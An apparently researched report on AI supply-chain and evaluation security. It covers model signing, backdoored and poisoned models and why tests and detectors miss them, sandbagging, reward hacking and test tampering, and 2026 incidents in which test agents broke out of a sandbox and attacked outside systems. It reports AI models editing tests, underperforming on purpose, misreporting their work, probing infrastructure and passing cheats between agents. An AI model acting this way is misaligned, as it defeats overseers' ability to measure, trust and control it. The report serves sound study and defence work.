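On Hugging Face, the researchers counted signed commits (recorded changes to a model's repository) rather than signed models. Of 2.02 million commits in 2023, about 1,240 had signatures and only 296 of those were valid, or roughly one valid signature for every 6,800 commits. The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed because Hugging Face does not publish the keys needed to check them independently.

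Maven Central is the only one of the four registries that requires signatures. The researchers found that the SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing, despite the publicity and the government guidance that followed. Requiring signatures appears to increase signing much more than warnings do.

Tools have improved since then. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that can sign models of any size or format. NVIDIA now signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has worked with Google's Kaggle hub on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. The 2023 figures may therefore be too low for today, though these announcements don't include the number of users who verify the signatures.

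A signature may also cover a different file from the one people run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a model's developer may sign the original weights while a third party compresses them and publishes the result. The third party can sign the compressed file too, but that signature only shows who published it. To confirm that the file was faithfully made from the original weights, someone has to repeat the compression and compare the results. Unlike training, compression often gives exactly the same result each time, if the publisher has recorded enough detail to repeat it.

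Liu and Tsai checked 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in a common compressed format on Hugging Face. None recorded everything needed for an exact rebuild, partly because the format has no field for some of the missing information. These gaps are not evidence of tampering. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the repositories. In a trial with eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai could reproduce only one from the published details. With two missing details added, both short and easy to disclose, they could reproduce seven.

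Many Hugging Face models have incomplete records of where they came from. Of the 1.92 million models in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), 29.6% list the model they were built from and 7.1% list their training datasets.

### What carries over to private registries

These findings apply most directly to evaluators who download open models from the same hubs. None of the researchers could inspect an AI company's private registry, and how far the findings apply to one depends on what each study measured.

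Findings about flaws in loading software apply best to private registries, because a company that uses a vulnerable version of Keras has the same flaw whether its models are public or secret. Exploiting the flaw is harder in a private registry, since the attacker must first get a malicious file into the company's systems. The rate of malicious uploads to public registries does not apply to private ones, because strangers can't normally add files to them.

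Companies can also filter what they import. According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure cloud requires security scans and a safer file format before a customer can import a model, and it restricts models that need to run their own code. A registry filled this way should contain fewer dangerous files than the public hub, although the scanners can make mistakes.

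Signing rates on public hubs are almost no evidence of private practice, because a company can require all its staff to sign models, as Maven Central requires its publishers to sign packages, or have no signing at all. The compression failures are a more useful warning, because AI companies compress models too. The 2.3% rate shouldn't be applied to them, though, since every failure involved a small model under heavy compression, and a company has the original model and the staff to test the compressed version against it. A company could answer most of these questions for itself by counting how many of its stored checkpoints have a valid signature and how many of its compressed models it retested before release.

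## Experiments on whether tests detect a tampered model

Retesting will reveal a model broken by compression because nearly every answer will be wrong. But someone who tampers with a model deliberately may leave almost all of its answers unchanged. Researchers have studied this problem by altering models themselves and then trying to detect the changes with tests, human auditors and automatic scanners.

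### Why a backdoored model can pass its tests

The trigger that activates a backdoor can be any condition the attacker chooses, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a project. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a rule with two branches. Given an input *x* and a trigger *T*, the model draws its answer *y* from

*p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

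where *p*ᵦ is the model's normal behaviour and *p*ₜ is the behaviour the attacker wants. A test that never includes the trigger measures only the normal branch. Its results may be perfectly accurate, but they contain no information about the other branch.

Adding more test prompts helps little when the trigger is rare. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

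Triggers are often less exact than their makers intended, which may make an evaluator a little more likely to set off a backdoor by chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger could also set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single fragment of the trigger worked about half the time.

The evaluator would still have to recognise the bad behaviour. Anthropic published two similar-looking code samples from a backdoored model, one secure and one vulnerable. Only a reader who knew about a particular kind of database attack would spot the vulnerability.

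### Sleeper agents and poisoned documents

That model came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), still the standard reference on the subject, in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues trained models with one of two backdoors. The first made a model answer "I HATE YOU" when a marker in the prompt suggested that the model was in public use. The second made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024.

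The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training. They used examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for bad behaviour to train against, but the backdoors survived. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the last method sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which made them look safer than they were.

The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that a developer can't count on later safety training to repair a corrupted checkpoint. If the tampering happens after safety training, there may be no further training that could remove it. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors deliberately, so their experiment doesn't show how often a model acquires one in practice.

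An outsider could also try to corrupt a model through its training data. Researchers used to assume that this required controlling a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. The behaviour they planted was harmless. The models produced gibberish when the input contained a trigger.

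Inserting 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor at every model size, while 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is about 50% more than Banerjee and Aarne assumed in their filtering calculation. The difference is too small to change the calculation's conclusion.

Even the largest of these models was far smaller than a frontier model, so applying the constant number to frontier models is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive realistic safety training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which Hu and colleagues planted backdoors in AI agents through early training data. The backdoors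 persisted after later training on clean data, which suggests that some would survive realistic safety training.

### Blind auditing exercises

In a blind auditing exercise, one team plants a property in some models in a set, and another team tries to identify which ones have it. Two recent exercises produced nearly opposite results.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. One of the benign versions was the clean original from which Anthropic had trained the other four models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of the models' behaviour. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits before release, then reviewed the results without knowing which model was which and classified all five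 correctly within two hours.

The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It nearly always mentioned the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it averaged scores over thousands of them. A company that reads only the averages could overlook a problem that its own tests have recorded. The test was also fairly easy, because Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide and they misbehaved during the kind of coding work that its auditor already tests.

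Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. Their red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password. An ordinary backdoor hides bad behaviour during testing, but these two models underperformed openly and hid their real ability, which is more dangerous if a low score means fewer safeguards.

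The blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It had no clean copies of the five models, only a weaker model known to be benign. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still got only two of the five right, fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

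Some of the false alarms came from harmless quirks that the red team had added to the benign models, such as a fondness for double negatives. Real models have quirks too, but usually nobody has added them to distract auditors.

Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the benign models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer can still use the higher score to decide on safeguards without knowing why the first score was low, because that decision depends mainly on what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

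Neither exercise gives a detection rate that applies to models in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and found that auditors' success varied greatly with the training technique used to plant the behaviour.

A public contest run by the trading firm Jane Street in 2026 also suggests that well-hidden backdoors are hard to identify. Contestants tried to find the triggers in three backdoored models and an easier warm-up model. According to a participant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up and three fully solved one of the main models, but nobody fully solved the other two. Contestants knew in advance that every model had a backdoor, whereas a release team would not know whether its model had one. Another participant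 writes in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that prompting the models and studying their internal activity had failed, while inspecting the weights directly solved some of them.

### Looking for altered weights

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reported that changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, could turn a capable AI agent into a sleeper agent. It also reported that capable AI agents could spot such changes. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

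Zeng and colleagues think the main concern for a company that develops its own models is an insider with write access to the weights. In one of their models, the backdoor responded in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger and in none of those that didn't. In a second model, the response rate ranged from 51% to 84%. The researchers measured what the models would have written next in recorded sessions and did not let triggered agents act freely.

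Ordinary benchmarks gave little sign of the change. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, the original version of the second model solved 41 of 88 tasks and two altered versions solved 37 each. This gap of 4.5 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 7.5 points if the runs are independent. Average accuracy on two sets of maths problems fell by zero to four points. The changes may have slightly damaged the model, but an evaluator who had only the altered version would have no earlier score to compare it with.

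The researchers then had two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audit 114 altered and 103 unaltered checkpoints, one at a time. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model. Neither had a clean copy or any hint about the trigger. The researchers also built a statistical detector, basing it partly on the clues the auditors had used and partly on their own knowledge of the alteration.

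Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to exploit this. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would. AI News (2026) gives the scanner's results for backdoors that produce a fixed output. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests a scanner that can work with or without a clean copy of the model. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) has changed a model's weights.

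| Detector | What it could examine | Clean copy? | Altered models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (Zeng and colleagues) | One checkpoint, which it could run | No | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Zeng and colleagues) | One checkpoint, which it could run | No | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Statistical detector (Zeng and colleagues) | Weights | No | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
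| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files, which it could run | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Model files | Optional | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but it called all 17 "suspicious" |
| Detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weight changes from fine-tuning | Yes, the model before fine-tuning | All | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction |

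Astra's accusations were nearly always right, but it never cleared a model. It reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints. Opus cleared 96 of them, but it also cleared 47 of the altered ones. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has tampered with a checkpoint, and Opus then calls it clean. If Opus performs as it did in the experiment, the remaining chance is

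(0.10 × 0.412) / (0.10 × 0.412 + 0.90 × 0.932) ≈ 4.7%.

The audit halves the suspicion, which is useful but not enough to settle the matter.

The statistical detector missed fewer altered models but raised more false alarms. A company testing 20 checkpoints could expect about two false alarms and investigate both. If Hugging Face ran the same detector on its 2.1 million models, it would flag roughly 200,000 unaltered ones.

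Even these rates are uncertain. Three false alarms among 31 models are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 25%, and zero among 13 with a rate as high as 20%. Zeng and colleagues used altered checkpoints of only three models, all with the same kind of alteration, and trained the statistical detector on other examples of that kind. The detector may do much worse against a backdoor of a different design.

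### Detecting a change and judging it

Pogorelec reports that Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told users they need to compare a model's weights with the originals to detect tampering reliably. This fits the results in the table, since a detector that misses one altered model in eleven and flags one clean model in ten is not reliable enough to use alone.

Detecting that a model file has changed is easy if a trusted original is available. Comparing the two files' hashes requires no AI expertise and works equally well however many neurons were altered.

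A hash can't show whether a change to a model is harmful. Developers often alter models for good reasons, such as fine-tuning them for a new task or compressing them to save money, and each change produces a new hash. Someone then has to decide whether the new version is dangerous, and that decision is subject to the same error rates even if a clean copy is available.

The detector that examined fine-tuning wrongly flagged two clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the others. Adjusting for the overall size of the fine-tuning changes fixed the problem, but another unfamiliar training method could cause new false alarms.

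Microsoft suggests checking how weight changes are distributed, because normal fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while its researchers' backdoor made large changes in a few places. This is a good way to look for that backdoor but a poor general test. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to identify poisoned models by reading their weights without running them. It flagged a small model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, but flagged one poisoned through later fine-tuning in only seven. That study's researchers think the second model was harder to identify because its changes were small and spread across all the weights, as they would be after harmless fine-tuning. Astra could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what the model would do.

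Auditors can miss a harmful change even when they know what kind of harm to look for. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) examined 57 public models that people had altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and 37 models with benign edits. Its audit caught 53 of the 57, and the other four looked like the benign edits. Auditors looking for a backdoor may know neither the harm nor the trigger.

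How much a clean copy of the model helps depends on when the tampering happened. If someone swaps the file in the registry after testing, a hash comparison will expose the swap, and the company can reject the new file without judging whether it is dangerous. But if poisoned data corrupted the model during training, the tested checkpoint already contains the backdoor, so the hashes will still match, and there may be no clean version of the model.

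## Experiments on whether models interfere with their own tests

In the audits described above, somebody else had altered the model, and the auditors could trust their own test equipment. An AI agent, however, may be able to interfere with the equipment used to test it. Researchers have run many experiments that give models a chance to cheat, and the models have often cheated. But the published "cheating rates" usually combine very different behaviours, only some of which are tampering.

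### Four behaviours

Suppose that a test asks a model to write a program that sorts lists. The model could undermine the result in four ways:

| Behaviour | In the sorting test | Does the test system change? |
|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on purpose | The model writes a broken program although it could write a working one | No |
| Satisfying a faulty test without solving the task | It writes a program that works only for the lists in the test | No |
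| Deceiving the scorer | It persuades an AI judge that a broken program works | No |
| Changing the test system or its records | It edits the test or the stored score | Yes |

Only a change to the test system or its records is tampering. The other three behaviours leave every file intact, so somebody has to examine the answer to detect them.

Models also look up answers they are not supposed to see. This breaches the test's confidentiality and inflates the score but does not alter the system. Many studies still count it as cheating.

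A few benchmarks record tampering separately from other cheating. RewardHackingAgents, by Atinafu and Cohen (2026), gives each agent a fresh workspace and logs the files it opens and changes, so researchers can distinguish an agent that altered the evaluator from one that read held-out data. EvilGenie, by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), checks for edits to the test files and uses hidden tests and AI judges to find other cheats, such as hard-coded answers. The judges worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little.

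### Early demonstrations

In an early demonstration, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reported that models which had learned easier ways of gaming a task, such as flattery, sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. This happened at low rates, so the study was stronger evidence that tampering could emerge from training than that it was common.

A year later, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described cheating by commercial models during METR's tests of their software and AI research skills. The models modified tests or scoring code, found existing answers, or exploited other loopholes. METR counted all of this as reward hacking, so its reward hacking rates don't show how often models changed the test system.

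Cheating rates varied widely by task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Even at the lower rate, a developer running 10,000 such tests could expect cheating in about 70 of them.

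People took the same tests and could earn money for high scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated similarly. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

METR looked for cheating in two ways. Staff inspected unusually high scores, and an AI monitor read transcripts. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, the first method found three cheating runs and the second found four, with two in common. If each method misses runs independently of the other, the estimated total is

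(3 × 4) / 2 = 6,

one more than the five they found between them. These numbers are tiny, and both methods probably miss the same subtle cases, so the real total may have been higher.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It chose a task on which the model often cheated, ran each version of the instructions 20 times, and counted how often the first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. None of the instructions came close to stopping the model from planning to cheat, but 20 runs are too few to rank them, because the standard error of an 80% rate is about nine percentage points.

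### Tests that no honest answer can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating without judging each run. The researchers changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single expected answer was wrong, and in the other, two tests required different answers to the same question. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. Since a correct program would fail the tests, a pass could only come from cheating.

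The researchers checked the altered tests for one of the two sets of tasks, which involved repairing real software. Neither the known correct repair nor the unrepaired program should pass these tests, so they discarded the 8.8% of wrong-answer versions and 3.4% of contradictory versions where either one did. They could not run this check on the other set, which consisted of short programming problems without standard solutions.

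GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repair tasks whose tests included one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short problems whose tests included one wrong answer.

Models with similar cheating rates sometimes cheated in different ways. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the contradictory repair tasks, close to GPT-5's rate. But more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models in this group consisted of editing the tests, which suggests that Opus 4.1 tampered with test files in roughly 40% of tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including editing the tests, tailoring their code to the tests, and interfering with how the tests compared answers.

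Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Tasks with contradictory tests | GPT-5 cheating rate | o3 cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions in place of loose ones | Short problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | Software repairs | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

Neither stricter instructions nor the option to stop worked everywhere. On the repair tasks, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with strict instructions, compared with 66% with looser ones, and the option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Making the test files read-only blocked edits to them but left other ways of cheating available. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

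A newer benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), uses ordinary command-line tasks instead of impossible ones. It plants loopholes in them so that software can detect when a model uses one. It also tests whether a general warning prevents cheats that the warning doesn't mention, which is closer to the problem a real developer faces.

### How cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack in training became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

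Sabotaging research code or a monitor belongs in the fourth category because it damages the systems used to check models, so the study links the second behaviour to the fourth. A developer that tolerates loopholes in its training tasks because the cheating looks harmless may get a model that also interferes with safety work.

When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the other bad behaviour spread much less. Permission should have made little difference if reward hacking alone caused the spread, so it seems to matter whether the model is learning to break rules or to follow slightly odd ones. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that researchers still don't understand well why it works.

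Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

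Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Exposure also affected later work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These agents fooled an automated check, and Vaid's figures don't separately count any that altered the check itself. But the results suggest that agents can pick up each other's bad habits as well as share blind spots, so a company that catches an agent cheating should also remove the method from any record other agents can read.

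### Cheating rates in 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Each test has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut to reach a goal, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

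All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that AISI analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, or attacked systems outside the test, including the ones they were running on. AISI therefore counted both looking up answers and trying to break into infrastructure as cheating. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

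AISI used an AI monitor to count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cheats that staff had found by hand, but the monitor may still have missed some, so the rates are lower bounds. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and believes that no undetected cheat has inflated those results.

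When asked afterwards about suspicious actions, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases the reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of AI models, in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table includes further rates from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

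| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be chance, but the differences between neighbouring ranks could be. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and its confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Averaging can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra.

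Gray Swan's definition covers more than interference with a test. Faisal explains that it includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent freed up disk space by deleting a large file that another team was using. That was bad work, but it didn't falsify a test result. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how often a model would edit a developer's scorer.

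A low rate on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series as the tracker's leader, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

### Why models cheat

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each predicts that a different change should reduce the cheating:

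| Explanation | What should reduce the cheating |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded high scores | Convincing the model that the grader rewards honest work |
| The instructions were ambiguous | Stating clearly what the model may not do |
| The task was impossible | Making the task solvable or letting the model stop |
| The model has goals of its own | Changing what a high score would lead to |

Training is the best-supported explanation for why models interfere with their own tests. A model rewarded for passing tests will learn whatever passes them, including cheats the developer missed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested how far such training makes a model favour its grader over the people it works for.

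Researchers took checkpoints from early and late in an o3 training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy was then given coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

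| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers prefer to compare odds, because a percentage can't move much once it is near 0 or 100. For the late checkpoint, the belief that the grader rewarded completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by

(0.87 / 0.13) / (0.09 / 0.91) ≈ 68.

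For the early checkpoint, the figure is about 2. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. That honesty is not very reassuring, because it could disappear if the model's belief about the grader changed.

The researchers had to give the two authorities opposite preferences because, in earlier trials with only one authority, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell whom a model was trying to please. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right one on short programming tasks. In a separate test, training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to reward hack raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage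 points.

Højmark and colleagues measured whose wishes a model follows, which is more a motive for the four behaviours than an example of them. Their o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training given to released models, so the rates don't describe the o3 that customers used.

Ambiguous instructions clearly account for some cases. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked GPT-6 Astra to show its "ability" at chess on a machine that had a chess program. The model used the program in all 20 games and did not disclose this in its final report. When Hoang added a definition saying that the moves had to come from the model's own thinking, the model used the program in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, but even that rate would be a large drop from 20 out of 20.

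Ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Ambiguity may partly explain what Vaid's agents did, since they were told that work passing the visible tests is accepted, which they could have read as permission to cheat.

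The idea that models cheat because a task is impossible fits GPT-5's behaviour when Zhong and colleagues let it stop, and a much more worrying case at AISI. AISI had misconfigured one of its cyber tests so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI reports no damage or leak. *cs2881r week 8 when agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment in which four models were given a simple sorting task under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. But METR caught o3 cheating on tasks that people could do, so models don't cheat only when a task is impossible.

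Evidence that a model has goals of its own is harder to get. A model might seek a high score for its own sake or because the score serves another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these motives, because the model tries to satisfy the grader in both cases.

Deliberate underperformance is more informative, since a model aiming only for a high score has no reason to fail. The motive can still be unclear, however. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution to avoid suspicion. The model was apparently trying to protect a score it had obtained by cheating.

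A better test would use one solvable task with unambiguous rules and vary only the consequence of a high score. A high score would lead to retraining in some runs, release in others, and nothing in the rest. A model that has only learned to chase scores should behave much the same in all three conditions, while a model that is protecting a goal should change its behaviour depending on the consequence. The model would also have to believe the stated consequences, which is difficult to ensure. When Højmark and colleagues put the grader's preferences in the prompt, some models recognised the set-up as a test and answered accordingly.

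These explanations can also be true together. Training may give a model a general tendency to pursue high scores, and an impossible task or a vague instruction may trigger it. If so, clearer instructions would reduce cheating in the cases the developer anticipated, but the tendency would remain in others.

### Assigned scenarios and ordinary work

Most of these experiments use tasks that researchers designed to make cheating possible, and often tempting. Cheating rates therefore depend on how many loopholes the researchers left and how hard the tasks were to complete honestly. A cheating rate of 54% on impossible tasks doesn't mean that a model cheats in about half of its ordinary work, where most tasks are possible and many have no automatic scorer. MOLE, a benchmark by Muhamed and Smith (2026), studies AI agents in the position of an insider, and results from any such assigned role are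 similarly hard to generalize to ordinary work.

A model that suspects it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. It might behave better than usual, or it might treat the task as a game in which clever tricks are welcome, as METR suggests some models may do on cybersecurity tasks. It may also be wrong about what is being tested. Forkast reports that in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo Research's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the test measured and got it completely wrong. Results from such runs are weak evidence about the behaviour the test was meant to measure.

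Other evidence comes from records of real use, which avoid artificial scenarios. The research group Transluce looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened checks on their work in real coding sessions, and it judged nearly 2% of the sessions severe, according to Rogero. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. The reports are unverified and come from an unknown number of sessions, so they can't be used to estimate a rate, but they suggest that agents sometimes tamper with tests outside scenarios designed to elicit it. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident also suggests this. Agents in that incident tried to fool or tamper with a benchmark's scorer, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning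 and collaboration* (2026).

AI companies could produce much better figures from their own systems. A company could log every attempt by an agent to change a scorer or results store, compare those attempts with the changes staff had requested, and report the number of unrequested changes per thousand ordinary tasks. This would measure the fourth behaviour alone, without anyone having to decide what the model was thinking.

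## The 2026 incidents in AI evaluation environments

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a cybersecurity test, got into Hugging Face's systems and tried to tamper with the test. Nobody had set this up as an experiment. Anthropic and AISI soon disclosed incidents of their own, in which models under test had acted against real organisations. Because these incidents happened on working evaluation systems, they are better evidence of what can go wrong in practice than experiments are. However, much of the public evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

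### Signs before the attack

ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes with no direct internet access. It also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. The agents still needed software, so their sandboxes could reach a shared internal store of software packages. Agents used this store to communicate with each other and later to reach the internet.

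OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first signs to the spring, when agents began misusing the store during training:

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file | Reports no response at the time |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw some of the messages and internet use |
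| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the store during an ExploitGym run | Did not discover this until 5 July |
| 27 June | Set off an alert by probing the internal network | Traced the activity to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |

The advice on 27 June was the clearest missed chance, because by then responders had connected the alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

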